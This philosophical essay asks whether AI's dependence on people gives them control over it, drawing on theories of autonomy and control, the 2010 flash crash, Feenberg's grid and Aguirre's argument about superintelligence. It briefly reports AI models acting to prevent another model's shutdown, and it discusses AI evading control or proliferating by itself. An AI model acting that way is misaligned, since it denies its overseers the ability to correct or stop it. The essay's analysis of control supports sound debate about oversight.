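In 2013 Roden thought that AI did not qualify as disconnected, because it needed people to build and maintain it and other human artefacts to power it. This is still true, but AI systems now do part of the building, and many researchers expect them to do much more. In *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems help to build better ones, which then help to build their own successors. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on an expert workshop in July 2025, describes two views of using AI in AI research. Some observers think that it leads towards full automation and could impair people's ability to understand and control AI. Others regard it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

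Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, provides some evidence. According to a summary of its figures by the Russian technology site iXBT, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person's work. The share of changes that staff delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

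The first two figures are compatible because completing a change involves more than writing the code. A programmer may tell an agent what to alter, reject its first attempt and correct a few lines of the second, and AI will still have written most of the code. A person checks every change before release, including those staff delegated entirely. People also remain central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training has gone wrong.

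The share of delegated changes is rising quickly, but two measurements five months apart are a poor basis for a forecast. The share would reach half of all changes in about three and a half years if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points every five months, or in about sixteen months if it kept growing by the same proportion.

Google's leaders have given differing accounts of AI self-improvement. The October safety report found no significant overall acceleration of AI research. That month Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the company was "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* (2026). The same article mentions that most researchers interviewed for a Gladstone AI report expected recursive self-improvement to emerge within three to twelve months.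 By the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was crediting self-improvement with the recent leap in his models' capabilities. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he also promised to retain human oversight, citing concerns about losing control.

AI can greatly speed up research while still needing researchers, so Kavukcuoglu's claim does not imply that Pichai was wrong. But his promise of oversight suggests that the company will eventually need people in the process less than it does now. If the work could continue without them, their involvement would depend on a policy that the company could change.

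An AI model that designed its successor without help would have gained only part of the independence Roden describes. People would have contributed little to the successor's design, but the successor would run on chips from their factories and electricity from their power stations. A model is easy to copy because it consists of computer files, but each copy needs suitable hardware. To leave the human network, machines would also have to make and power that hardware, which involves mines, factories and transport as well as software. DeepMind's figures on code changes do not measure progress towards leaving that network.

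### Ends that nobody gave the machine

A machine could have its own goals and still depend on people to pay for its electricity. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes *weak autonomy*, in which a system chooses its own means to goals that others have defined, from *strong autonomy*, in which it also sets its own goals and values. A weakly autonomous system must be able to perceive, remember, describe and act on the world, and to choose its actions by weighing what it perceives and remembers. A strongly autonomous system must also be able to modify itself by rebuilding its other functions, including the standards it uses to evaluate what to do.

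Self-modification may be necessary for strong autonomy, but it is hardly sufficient. A program that replaced its goals at random would be modifying itself, but we would not say it had set its own goals. Gransche would add that a program that revised its goals by some standard must have got that standard from outside.

Even without strong autonomy, a machine can also acquire an aim that nobody gave it. Fourie explains this by Aristotle's notion of hypothetical necessity, in which some things are necessary for achieving a given end. A system with a long task has to keep running and may need more resources, so it may come to pursue both without being asked. Other aims may arise when training, users' requests and the system's surroundings combine in a way nobody planned. In Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), researchers report that AI models acted to prevent another model's shutdown although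 nobody had given them that goal, but do not claim that the models had genuine intentions.

Aims like these are independent of what people intended, but the machine may not have chosen them either. They are already a problem for control, because someone has to notice that the machine is pursuing them and be able to correct it. People can do this without first settling whether the aims are really the machine's own.

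Some people would say that a machine's aims are its own only if it has free will. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that an AI system could have it. He sets three conditions. The system must be an agent that pursues goals based on something like beliefs and desires, it must have alternatives to choose from, and its beliefs, desires and intentions must make the difference to what it does. For example, List's intention to vote "yes" in a committee causes him to raise his arm, since without it he would have kept his arm down.

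One objection is that a computer program may have no alternatives, because its exact internal state determines what it does next. List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. A description of every operation in a computer's circuits may allow only one next step, while a description of its beliefs and goals allows several. He thinks the second description is the relevant one for choice, in people as well as machines. Critics who think a real choice must be open at every level will not accept this, but their standard might also rule out free will in people.

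List attributes free will to a system only if treating it as a choosing agent explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives do. Without this requirement, the conditions could seem too easy to meet, since one can say that a thermostat "believes" the room is too cold and "chooses" to turn on the heating. A thermostat and a simple chess computer both fail the test, because their behaviour can be explained just as well by a fixed rule that takes them from one state to the next. An AI system might pass if it were too complex to explain in this mechanical way in practice.

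The philosopher Sven Nyholm objects that AI systems do not act on their own, because people initiate and supervise what they do. List answers that a system which acts only when prompted may be like a hibernating animal, whose agency is temporarily dormant. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for a long period and responds to threats nobody had defined in advance. He does not claim to settle whether any current system has free will, and he does not think free will alone would make a system conscious or morally responsible.

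An agent can have free will in this sense without choosing its own ends, because List's conditions require it to act on its desires but not to have chosen them. A waiter can decide freely how to deal with a difficult customer even though the restaurant assigned him that table. Other people can also predict and influence what a free agent does. List's friends can predict that he will order a drink without alcohol because he always does, and he notes that giving people information and motives usually influences them more effectively than interfering with their brains.

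Michael Wheeler sets a higher standard in a handbook chapter also called *Autonomy*. He asks what a machine would need in order to become the kind of superintelligence people fear, with interests that diverge from ours. He begins with three aspects of autonomy from the philosopher Margaret Boden: how far experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct an agent's behaviour, how far those mechanisms organised themselves rather than following an external design, and how far the agent can reflect on and change them. Wheeler thinks a fully autonomous agent must also be able to form its own life-plan and revise it in the light of experience.

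He does not rule out such a machine. One theory uses Bayesian inference, a method of updating beliefs on new evidence, to explain how people take on new values, and AI researchers have long used the same method. But he leaves open what would make a life-plan the machine's own, because the answer depends on what a self is.

Wheeler suggests that the milder autonomy of self-driving cars and weapons may be a more pressing concern, because people are already handing control to such machines. These machines can do great harm without having any plan. An Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected a pedestrian six seconds before it struck and killed her, but classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. About a second before the impact, its software determined that hard braking was needed, but automatic emergency braking was unavailable, partly because Uber had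 turned off the car's factory-fitted system. The car still had the goal people had given it, but it failed to recognise what was in front of it, and the arrangements for stopping it failed too.

He ends by suggesting that full autonomy might be part of the remedy for the dangers of mild autonomy. A machine that knew how its actions would affect sentient beings, and could reflect on this, might avoid harm that a simpler machine would cause unknowingly. He thinks it would be even more likely to do so if it could form and revise a life-plan, provided that the plan came from an understanding of people and empathy for them. He acknowledges that some commentators doubt this is possible.

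But a machine does not need a life-plan to take harm into account. Its designers could give it the goal of avoiding harm, and it could work out how to do so with only weak autonomy. With a life-plan of its own, it could also decide that something else mattered more. If its judgment were good, people might get better results than from present machines, but they would be relying on that judgment instead of their own ability to correct the machine. Wheeler, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, notes that people can sometimes control a self-controlling agent by controlling the circumstances it responds to. This works only if they can predict the response, which is harder when the agent can revise the plan behind it.

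## Does a technology's dependence on people put people in control of it?

Most arguments about control of technology hastily infer either that people control it because it depends on them, or that they cannot control it because it is independent of them. An example of the first inference is that whoever pays for a data center's electricity controls the AI model running there, because the model cannot run without power. Those who think that technology as a whole develops independently of people often make the second.

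A single technology that depends on people but is not under their control would show that dependence does not guarantee control. To recognise such a case, we need a fairly exact idea of control.

### What control requires

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers rarely explain what there is to lose, even in long discussions of losing control of AI. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Winning a lottery is not control, because nobody can do it reliably without cheating. Nobody controls the sunrise either, even though it happens every morning as people want, because it would happen whatever they did.

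So far, control has meant getting the outcome one wants from a thing and correcting the thing when it departs from that outcome. This definition takes people's wants as given, whereas Chin and colleagues count setting and changing goals as part of control. Their broader definition helps identify a loss of control in what Winner called reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit the available means. Chin and colleagues describe a research field that at first wants to publish good research and later wants to publish a lot of it. The field may meet its new target every year, but it has lost control because the target no longer serves its original purpose. Comparing a goal with the purpose behind it does not help if the highest purpose has changed too, because there is no higher purpose to compare it with.

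They also treat control as the ability to achieve goals rather than to command things. A farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry. A sailor cannot change the wind but can still reach an upwind harbour by zigzagging.

Control in this sense has four requirements. In an office heating system, for example, somebody has to choose a temperature and be able to change it. The system has to repeatedly measure the temperature, select a response and carry it out, which engineers call a control loop. It also needs enough capacity to handle the weather, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called *requisite variety*. A boiler lacks this if it is too weak for a blizzard, or if it is powerful enough but its owner has set it never to run at full power. Finally, if parts of a system have their own goals, these must not defeat the overall goal. A company fails this requirement if one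 manager keeps dismissing staff to cut costs while another keeps hiring to raise output.

None of these requirements is about whether the technology would exist without people, which is a first reason to doubt both inferences. An off switch meets only part of one requirement, though people often treat it as proof of control. It lets somebody stop the technology, but it does not indicate when they should, and it cannot produce any other result.

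### Control at different levels

Chin and colleagues use the example of a delivery company to show that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. The company controls when parcels arrive by setting routes and offering bonuses, but it does not control how its drivers steer. If a driver skids off the road, the driver has lost control of the truck, but the company can still deliver the goods by sending another truck. If a driver steals the goods, the company has lost control of the delivery, even though the driver has full control of the truck and nothing has broken down.

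Trying to keep control at every level can be self-defeating. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which more control in one area tends to mean less in another. A manager who dictates every step to people working on a difficult problem may prevent them from solving it.

They also discuss the Titanic. On their account, the ship could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five, and the crew lost control of the ship. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably still have reached New York, though later than planned. Those who survived lost their belongings but still reached America.

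The company and the ship could both survive small failures because they had reserves, such as a second truck or a compartment that was still dry. Without such reserves, a failure at a low level quickly becomes a failure at a higher one. If an earthquake stops most of the drivers from working, the company can no longer deliver on time.

People at the same level can also lose control when their technologies interact. Chin and colleagues mention two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs reacted to each other until a book cost more than $23 million. This could happen if one program always set its price 1% below its rival's and the other always set its price 25% above, because each round would raise both prices by almost a quarter. Each program would follow its owner's rule exactly, but neither owner would want the result. Either owner could stop the increases by entering a sensible price,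 but would have to notice them first.

### Four combinations of dependence and control

If either inference were valid, one combination of dependence and control would be impossible. In fact there are examples of all four.

| | People control it | People do not control it |
|---|---|---|
| **It depends on people** | A hammer | A financial market |
| **It does not depend on people** | A dammed river | An earthquake |

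A hammer depends on people because someone has to make it and someone has to pick it up before it does anything. The person using it also controls it, but that control comes from seeing where each blow lands and adjusting the next one. A blindfolded carpenter would have less control over the hammer, even though it would depend on people just as much.

A financial market depends on people at every moment, since prices exist only while people make offers. Yet traders jointly produce a share's price without anybody deciding what it will be. This makes the market a better counterexample to the claim that dependence gives people control than the rabbits that overran Australia, which needed people to bring them there but could then live without them. Some people do control other things about a market, since an exchange can suspend trading and a government can tax it.

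A river does not depend on people to exist, but people can still control its flow. Engineers do this by measuring the water level behind a dam and opening or closing its gates. Their control has limits. In 1983, meltwater filled Lake Powell, behind the Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona, so fast that engineers fixed plywood boards on top of the spillway gates to hold it back. Not everyone shares this control either, since farmers downstream may have no say in when the gates open.

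A dammed river does not depend on people for its existence or its water, but its level depends on the people who work the gates. A thing may depend on people in order to exist, or what it does may depend on what they choose. Control always involves the second kind of dependence, which engineers created in the river's case when they built the dam.

People have some control over the harm an earthquake does, even though the second inference looks as obvious here as the first did with the hammer. They cannot prevent a large earthquake or choose when it happens, but they can reduce the number of deaths. In 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed at least 100,000 people in Haiti, while a magnitude 8.8 earthquake killed about 500 in Chile. Haiti's earthquake was closer to a big city, but Chile also had much stricter building rules.

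### What would make the inferences valid

The market refutes the first inference and the river refutes the second, but each inference can be repaired by adding premises.

A technology's dependence on people gives them control of it only if four further conditions hold. They must be able to agree on a goal, and to tell what the technology is doing in time to act. Changing their contribution must also bring about the outcome they want, without making them lose something they want more. A person using a hammer meets all four conditions without thinking about them, which is why the inference from dependence to control seems to need no extra premises. The people who keep a power grid running meet fewer of them. They could shut the grid down tomorrow, but that would not give them cheaper or cleaner electricity, and they would lose the hospitals and everything else that relies on the grid.

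The repaired argument relies mostly on its added premises, although dependence still gives the conclusion some support. When a thing needs people's support, they can threaten to withdraw it, as workers do when they threaten to strike. But they hold this power jointly. Although a dictator depends on his subjects' obedience, each subject may be unable to disobey safely on their own.

The second inference needs the stronger premise that nothing people could do would change the outcome they care about. It is not enough that the thing would exist without them. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the stronger premise, so the argument has to be about whether that premise is true. It is true of an earthquake's force but not of the number of deaths, which people can reduce.

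The claim "we cannot control it" may also be true only for a time. Chin and colleagues note that for most of human history nobody could plausibly have aimed to put a person on the Moon, but by the middle of the twentieth century somebody could. Similarly, a river that nobody can control today may have a dam in ten years. The claim may therefore mean that we have not yet built the means of control or that no means could work, and only the second meaning supports giving up.

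Some social theorists would say that the stronger premise holds for every complex social system. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec, who argue that outsiders can only "perturb" such a system, never command it. Instead of control, Watson and Brezovec recommend "attunement", which means observing how a system operates and intervening in ways that fit its logic. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they call control. That seems right, because people who can reliably get the outcome they want by shaping a system's conditions do not need to be able to give it orders.

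For technology as a whole, the premise would be that technology would take much the same course whatever people did. Ellul comes close to this when he predicts that governments that resist technical progress will eventually lose. But bans and treaties have changed the course of particular technologies, which makes the premise hard to assume.

### Ten trading programs

People can lose control of something even when they control each of its parts. Suppose ten people each own a program that trades the same share. The first program sells when the price has fallen 1% from where it started, the second at 2%, and so on up to the tenth at 10%. Each program sells once, and each sale lowers the price by another 1% of its starting value.

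Now some bad news lowers the price by 1%. This triggers the first program, whose sale brings the fall to 2%. That triggers the second program, and so on until the tenth program sells and the fall reaches 11%, of which the news directly caused one point.

If the fourth owner had chosen a threshold of 5% instead of 4%, the first three programs would still have sold and brought the fall to 4%. No other program was set to sell at 4%, so the fall would have stopped there instead of reaching 11%, even with the same news and the other nine programs unchanged.

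In general, the price stops falling at the smallest total fall *d* for which *d* = *s* + *N*(*d*), where *s* is the initial shock and *N*(*d*) is the number of programs whose thresholds are at or below a fall of *d*, all in percentage points. With the original thresholds, a fall of 4 triggers four programs, and 1 + 4 is more than 4, so the price keeps falling. With the changed threshold, a fall of 4 triggers only three programs, and 1 + 3 is exactly 4, so the fall stops there.

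Every owner can switch off their program, and after a 1% shock this would be surprisingly effective. If the seventh owner did it in time, the fall would stop at 7%. But the owner couldn't know this without knowing all the other thresholds. The owner sees only that the price is dropping and that switching off the program means holding shares that may soon be worth less. When the fourth owner picked 5% instead of 4%, that choice prevented most of the fall, though the owner didn't intend this and may never find out.

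With a slightly larger shock, owners lose even this power. If the news lowers the price by 2%, all ten programs sell and the price falls by 12% in total. Switching off any one program reduces the fall only to 11%, because the price drops past the gap that program leaves. At least two owners would have to switch off their programs to stop the selling earlier. No owner can rely on an off switch to get a particular result, so none of them controls the fall, even though the programs depend completely on their owners.

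Somebody else could control the fall. An exchange that knew all ten thresholds could limit it by making a few owners change theirs. The programs would be just as autonomous as before, since each would still run without its owner's intervention.

The example leaves out buyers, and real sales do not move prices in equal steps. It proves that people can control the parts without controlling the whole, but not that real markets work this way.

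### The flash crash of May 2010

Something similar happened in a real market on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points and regained most of the loss the same afternoon. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of the findings that two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published that autumn. At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous about European debt, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

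The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using both human traders and programs that factored in price and time. This sale took 20 minutes. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, bought many of the first contracts and soon began trading contracts back and forth among themselves. In about 15 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

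This trading raised the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. If volume rises from 20,000 to 60,000 contracts a minute, a target of 9% rises from 1,800 to 5,400, even if nobody new wants to keep the contracts. The program's designers had used volume to gauge how much the market could absorb, but that afternoon it was a poor measure. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the control loop failed at sensing.

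The price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. Then an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds, buyers came back, and the price began to recover. The fund's program kept selling for about another five minutes while prices rose. It followed the same rule during the fall and the recovery, so the rule alone cannot explain the fall.

MarketWatch blamed an algorithm in its headline, whereas CNNMoney (2010) reported that a large investor using automated software had sparked the crash. CNNMoney's version is better because, as the regulators pointed out, a customer with a large order has to choose how much human judgment to involve, although the investor did not choose the crash. Many people blamed the fund manager Waddell & Reed, which the official report does not name. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* quotes the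 firm's reply that its 75,000 contracts were just 1% of the day's trading, and that the market normally absorbs such trades easily. This helps explain why the firm might not have expected the crash, but it does not clear the firm, since 1% of a day's trading is a much bigger share of the trading in the 20 minutes it took to sell the contracts.

American prosecutors later added to the regulators' account. In 2015 they charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and said that this had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. If the prosecutors were right, one person deliberately pushed prices down that day but could not control how far they fell.

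In the market for individual shares, the off switches let firms keep control of their own risks but made the market harder for anyone to control. Many firms had set their systems to pause after a sudden change in price, so that staff could check what was going on. This was sensible for each firm, but these firms normally stood ready to buy. Switching off a system therefore often removed a buyer, rather than a seller as in the example of the ten programs. When many firms withdrew together, some sellers found almost no buyers, and shares changed hands for as little as a cent. Others sold for as much as $100,000. The exchanges later agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades.

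The exchanges and regulators were better placed to control the market, as far as anyone could, by finding and closing gaps in their tools. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011), which advised the two regulators, explained that under the rules of the time, a 10% fall in the Dow after 2:30 p.m. did not halt trading. It thought the five-second halt had worked well but doubted that five seconds would be enough if real news were driving prices down. By then the regulators had also introduced a five-minute pause for many shares whenever the price moved 10% within five minutes. The committee supported this but pointed out that one mistaken trade could set off a pause, which would continue even if buyers had returned. It recommended adding price limits, which would let trading return to normal as soon as buyers came back.

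### Feenberg's grid

Feenberg's grid sorts theories by whether they call technology neutral and whether they call it autonomous. It is one of the best-known attempts to connect what technology is with what people can do about it. Feenberg illustrates two of its four positions with Japan. In the late nineteenth century, the Meiji government was instrumentalist: it expected to use imported Western technology to strengthen the country without giving up traditional values. When those values began to weaken, determinism looked more plausible, since society seemed to be adapting to the technology. Feenberg thinks the case is still undecided, because Japan has remained somewhat distinctive. But a substantivist could also claim the case, since a technology that undermines a society's values hardly looks neutral.

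Determinists, such as Marx and the postwar modernization theorists, have usually been optimistic about technology's advance, whereas substantivists find it threatening. Feenberg illustrates this fear with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where factories produce people to fit the jobs the system needs done.

Feenberg himself holds the fourth position, critical theory, and defends it by comparing efficiency to a picture frame. All the pictures in a museum have frames, but that is not why they are there. Similarly, every technology has to be efficient in some way, but efficiency does not determine which values it serves, and efficient weapons serve very different values from efficient medicines. He adds that people can choose between these possibilities, but only at a higher level than the instrumentalist has in mind. A gun's owner decides whether to fire it, whereas a legislature decides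 whether people will live in a society where most of their neighbours are armed.

The delivery company illustrates this same point about levels, which also helps explain part of substantivism. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg interprets Heidegger as worrying less that machines have taken over than that people unwittingly make many other choices each time they choose to use them. For instance, families that buy cars control the purchase but not whether their city comes to depend on driving.

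Feenberg's grid opposes "autonomous" to "humanly controlled", so it makes lack of control part of what "autonomous" means, as Winner's broad use of "autonomous technology" does. This is harmless in a grid meant to classify theories, and Feenberg does not infer a lack of control from independent existence. But anyone who uses the grid in an argument must first show that the next step in technology's development is not up to us. Evidence that machines run unattended, or that two inventors had the same idea in the same year, does not show this.

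The word "us" is another difficulty, because a technology's next step may be up to some people and not to others, and the grid has no separate place for this. Feenberg's later *Critical Constructivism* distinguishes control from above, in which managers direct subordinates without answering to them, from control from below, in which people choose who coordinates their work. It adds collegial control, in which skilled staff such as teachers keep much of their independence and formally advise those in charge. Feenberg calls the managers' freedom under control from above "operational autonomy", and thinks they use it to choose machines that preserve their power. To the workers who have to use these machines, technology may seem to develop by itself, even though managers chose every machine.

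Even managers may have little choice. Feenberg follows Marx in calling capitalism a system of "impersonal" domination, because owners who do not respond to competition go out of business. Much like the owners of the ten programs, business owners make their own decisions, but the arrangement leaves them few workable options.

Feenberg thinks people can change the arrangement, and supports this by comparing technology with the economy, which people once thought as far beyond human control as the movements of the planets. In the preface to *Questioning Technology* he calls technology "a second nature just as contingent on human action as the economy". On its own, this comparison would repeat the first inference, since the ten programs are also contingent on human action. But he also argues that people need institutions through which to exercise control, which supplies some of the missing premises.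 The history of economic policy supports this argument. To influence inflation and unemployment, governments needed statistics to track them and central banks and taxes to respond, not just the knowledge that markets are made of people. Even with these tools, they have often failed.

### When "autonomous" changes its meaning

An argument can also go wrong because a word changes its meaning halfway through, which logicians call *equivocation*. Consider the following argument about the fund's selling program:

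1. The program is autonomous.
2. Nobody controls what is autonomous.
3. Therefore nobody controls the program.

The first premise is true if "autonomous" means that the program runs without intervention, as the CFTC says automated trading strategies often do. The second premise is true by Feenberg's definition of the word. But the argument works only if the word means the same thing in both premises. If it means "runs without intervention" in both, the second premise is false, since a drone that flies back to base by itself is doing what its operators want. If it means "not up to us" in both, the first premise assumes the conclusion.

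The same mistake can make people feel safer than they should. Someone may argue that a machine is not autonomous because people set its goals, and that people therefore control it. This argument shifts from roughly Kant's meaning of "autonomous" to Feenberg's. The fund's program had no goals of its own and did exactly what its instructions specified, which was part of the problem.

Some arguments keep the same definition but shift between the parts of a technology and the whole. A trader who says the market is under control because every program in it has an owner is inferring control of the whole from control of the parts. A company that says regulating its product is pointless because nobody can stop technology is making the opposite inference, from the whole to one part. But the ban on CFCs did not require stopping technology as a whole.

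The first inference, from "it depends on us" to "we control it", has a similar fault, because "us" and "we" can refer to different people. According to *The Flash Crash*, a study of that day's trading, 15,422 traders dealt in the main E-Mini contract on 6 May. "Us" can refer to all of them, because the market consisted of their offers. But "we" has to refer to somebody who could have chosen a price and brought it about, and the traders had no way of choosing anything together.

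## How does each reading shape the argument over controlling AI?

Arguments about controlling AI often start from a claim about what AI is. Some writers call it a tool, others an agent, and others one more part of a technological society that people no longer direct. None of these descriptions settles whether people can control AI, so each writer's conclusion depends heavily on their other assumptions.

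### AI as a tool

The historian Yuval Noah Harari said in a television interview that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, replies that he has it the wrong way round. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. An agent acts with forethought and intention, and monitors and reflects on what it does.
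2. Present machines cannot do this.
3. AI is therefore a tool.
4. Tools should stay under human control and serve human purposes.

This is the instrumental reading at the device level. Margaryan argues for what should happen and doesn't claim that people's control is secure. She warns that people may come to depend on AI tools and the logic built into them. She also cites the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined people setting goals while computers did the routine work, but admitted that people might end up serving the machines.

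The second premise is disputable, because AI agents now write plans, check their progress and change course when a plan fails. Margaryan would probably deny that this is real forethought, since she objects to equating "algorithmic functionality" with agency. She may be right, but the distinction matters little for control. Someone trying to control the system needs to know whether it will find a way around an obstacle, and it can do that with only a working imitation of forethought.

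Her view is more persuasive as advice to designers. She endorses a proposal by Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas that people should develop AI systems as intelligent tools rather than as substitutes for human agency. Nobody would need this advice if AI could only ever be a tool. It is useful only if people can also build AI in ways that leave them fewer of the decisions.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely less on definitions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which had large effects, but only after decades, because organisations had to learn how to use them. They infer that people will have time to adapt and can keep control through fairly ordinary measures such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. They offer "normal" as a description of present AI, a forecast and a recommendation. They later explained that a normal technology need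 not be predictable.

Narayanan and Kapoor also treat AI as an instrument, but their argument rests on a claim about how quickly organisations adopt it, which evidence can confirm or refute. The best reply is that slow adoption protects people only from harm that AI does after it is adopted. A system can also do harm while its developer is testing it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that secure testing is the sort of ordinary measure they recommend.

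### Who holds power over AI

*Beyond control* (Hipólito and Podosky, 2025) rejects both the idea that AI is an entity beyond human control and the idea that it is a neutral tool. It sorts views of AI into the same four positions as Feenberg's grid and takes the critical theory position.

They argue that AI may well seem uncontrollable because of relations of power in society, not because it exists independently of human minds. Organisations whose motives may not match the public interest control AI, and the people affected mistake this for a machine that nobody controls. AI can therefore still be controlled, and people should discuss how to govern it instead of panicking.

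The instrumental reading explains some cases well. Suppose a bank's program turns down a loan application and nobody will tell the applicant why. The applicant has no control over the program, but the bank chose it and can overrule it. Calling the program uncontrollable would understate the bank's responsibility.

The argument that the public can regain control of AI because somebody else has power over it needs two further premises. The organisation in charge must be able to control the system, and the public must be able to make the organisation use that ability differently. Both are plausible for the bank, since its staff can reverse a decision and a legislature can give applicants the right to a human review.

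The first premise fails if a system does something that its owner neither wants nor notices. The public could then take over the company and still not control the system, because the company didn't control it either. The second premise fails if the company operates abroad, or if regulators know too little about its systems to regulate it sensibly. The votes on data centers show that the public can sometimes defeat the industry, but those votes were about where companies build, which is something companies do control.

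Hipólito and Podosky contrast an AI that is independent of human minds with one that powerful organisations control. But people could also make a system for their own purposes and find that it behaves in ways none of them wants. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) makes a similar case to theirs but allows for this possibility, describing AI as something organisations design and use for their own purposes, "sometimes with unintended side-effects". It dismisses the contrast of "human versus machine" as science fiction that hides questions of power. That dismissal is reasonable if the side effects are small, but knowing who holds power solves only part of the problem if they are large.

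### AI as an agent

Harari calls AI the first technology that can make decisions by itself, and concludes that it could take power away from people. If he means only decisions at run time, AI is not the first, because the share-buying program that breaks ties alphabetically also makes them, and it threatens nobody's power. His conclusion requires AI to decide so well, and about so many things, that people either hand their decisions over to it or cannot stop it from making them.

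That claim concerns capability, not independent existence. An employer who lets a program reject job applicants has given it power over them, although the program has no ends of its own and the employer can delete it. Margaryan cites Thomas Fuchs for the related point that the agency people seem to transfer to machines really goes to those who design and control the machines.

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues that people are on course to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than they are, and that they would have almost no meaningful control over it. He says meaningful control requires being able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

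He gives three arguments. First, control would be a contest that people would lose to something faster and better at strategy, however tightly they restricted it at first. Second, even a system whose goals matched theirs perfectly would think too fast, and in too complex a way, for them to meaningfully direct it. Third, companies and countries are racing each other and save money by delegating, so they will weaken whatever controls they have.

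Aguirre illustrates the problem of speed with a chief executive who experiences one hour for every fifty that pass for the staff, so a year of business goes by in about a week of the executive's time. By the time the executive has read a report and replied, the staff have moved on to something else.

Very little of this requires ontological autonomy. The argument about a contest depends on AI having goals that conflict with people's, but a careless instruction could produce those. The argument about speed doesn't depend on any conflict, and the one about racing is mainly about people. Independent existence matters only where Aguirre mentions that AI systems might proliferate by themselves, because switching off the original would not then stop them.

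The East India Company offers a partial parallel. In the days of sail, its directors in London waited many months for a reply from India. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, fought expensive wars that the directors disliked, and by the time he left in 1805 he had greatly enlarged the company's territory. The directors couldn't correct him in time, even though he depended on others for his office, troops and money and so was not independent of them in any ontological sense.

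A slow executive can make the staff wait for approval before any major decision. This slows the company but keeps the executive in control of those decisions. Aguirre would reply that a competitor without such a rule will overtake the company, and that a superintelligence with conflicting goals might find a way around the rule. The first objection depends on how people compete, which they could change by agreement. The second is harder to answer because it applies even if they cooperate.

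The case of perfectly matched goals is less convincing. If a system reliably does what people want and accepts correction, they control it even if they cannot follow its reasoning. But they might be unable to tell such a system from one that only appears to share their goals.

Aguirre does not think control is impossible in principle. He accepts there may be a technical route to it through formally verified systems, which are mathematically proved to have certain properties. Developers would have to expand these systems' abilities gradually and with extreme care, which he says would almost completely reverse current practice.

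Aguirre distinguishes tools, which give power to people, from autonomous AI, which increasingly absorbs it. The newsletter Import AI takes this to mean that humanity could survive superintelligence and still have unintentionally disempowered itself. Aguirre concludes that the race to build such AI is self-defeating, since the winner would soon lose control of what it had built. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) had already proposed that people stay away from superintelligence and build AI tools instead. He and Margaryan therefore recommend much the same thing for opposite reasons, since she thinks that AI is a tool and he thinks that the AI that companies are racing to build would not be one.

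### Technology that is already out of control

Heystee (2023) argues in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* that warnings like Aguirre's come too late. Heystee calls something out of control if it acts against human interests or purposes and there is no obvious way to bring it back in line with them. On Ellul's account, modern society pursues maximum efficiency regardless of human ends. Heystee concludes that technology is already out of control, and that those who warn about a future AI have overlooked this.

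The argument is about technology as a whole and does not require an independent being. Heystee rewrites some of Ellul's claims so that people, rather than technique, are acting, and avoids the word "rogue" because it suggests an opponent. People in a technological society mostly cooperate, since their education and work teach them to want what technique can provide.

Heystee argues that Nick Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns about AI, make three mistakes. They expect a particular machine to go out of control, whereas the drive for efficiency is everywhere and cannot be switched off. They also assume that people can still redirect the development of AI, and that the danger lies in the future.

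Even if the argument shows that society does not pursue human ends, Heystee's definition requires it to show that society works *against* them. A factory that makes antibiotics as cheaply as possible may be run only for efficiency and still give patients exactly what they need. Heystee would say that people have learned to want the things technique is good at supplying, but the desire to recover from pneumonia rarely has to be learned.

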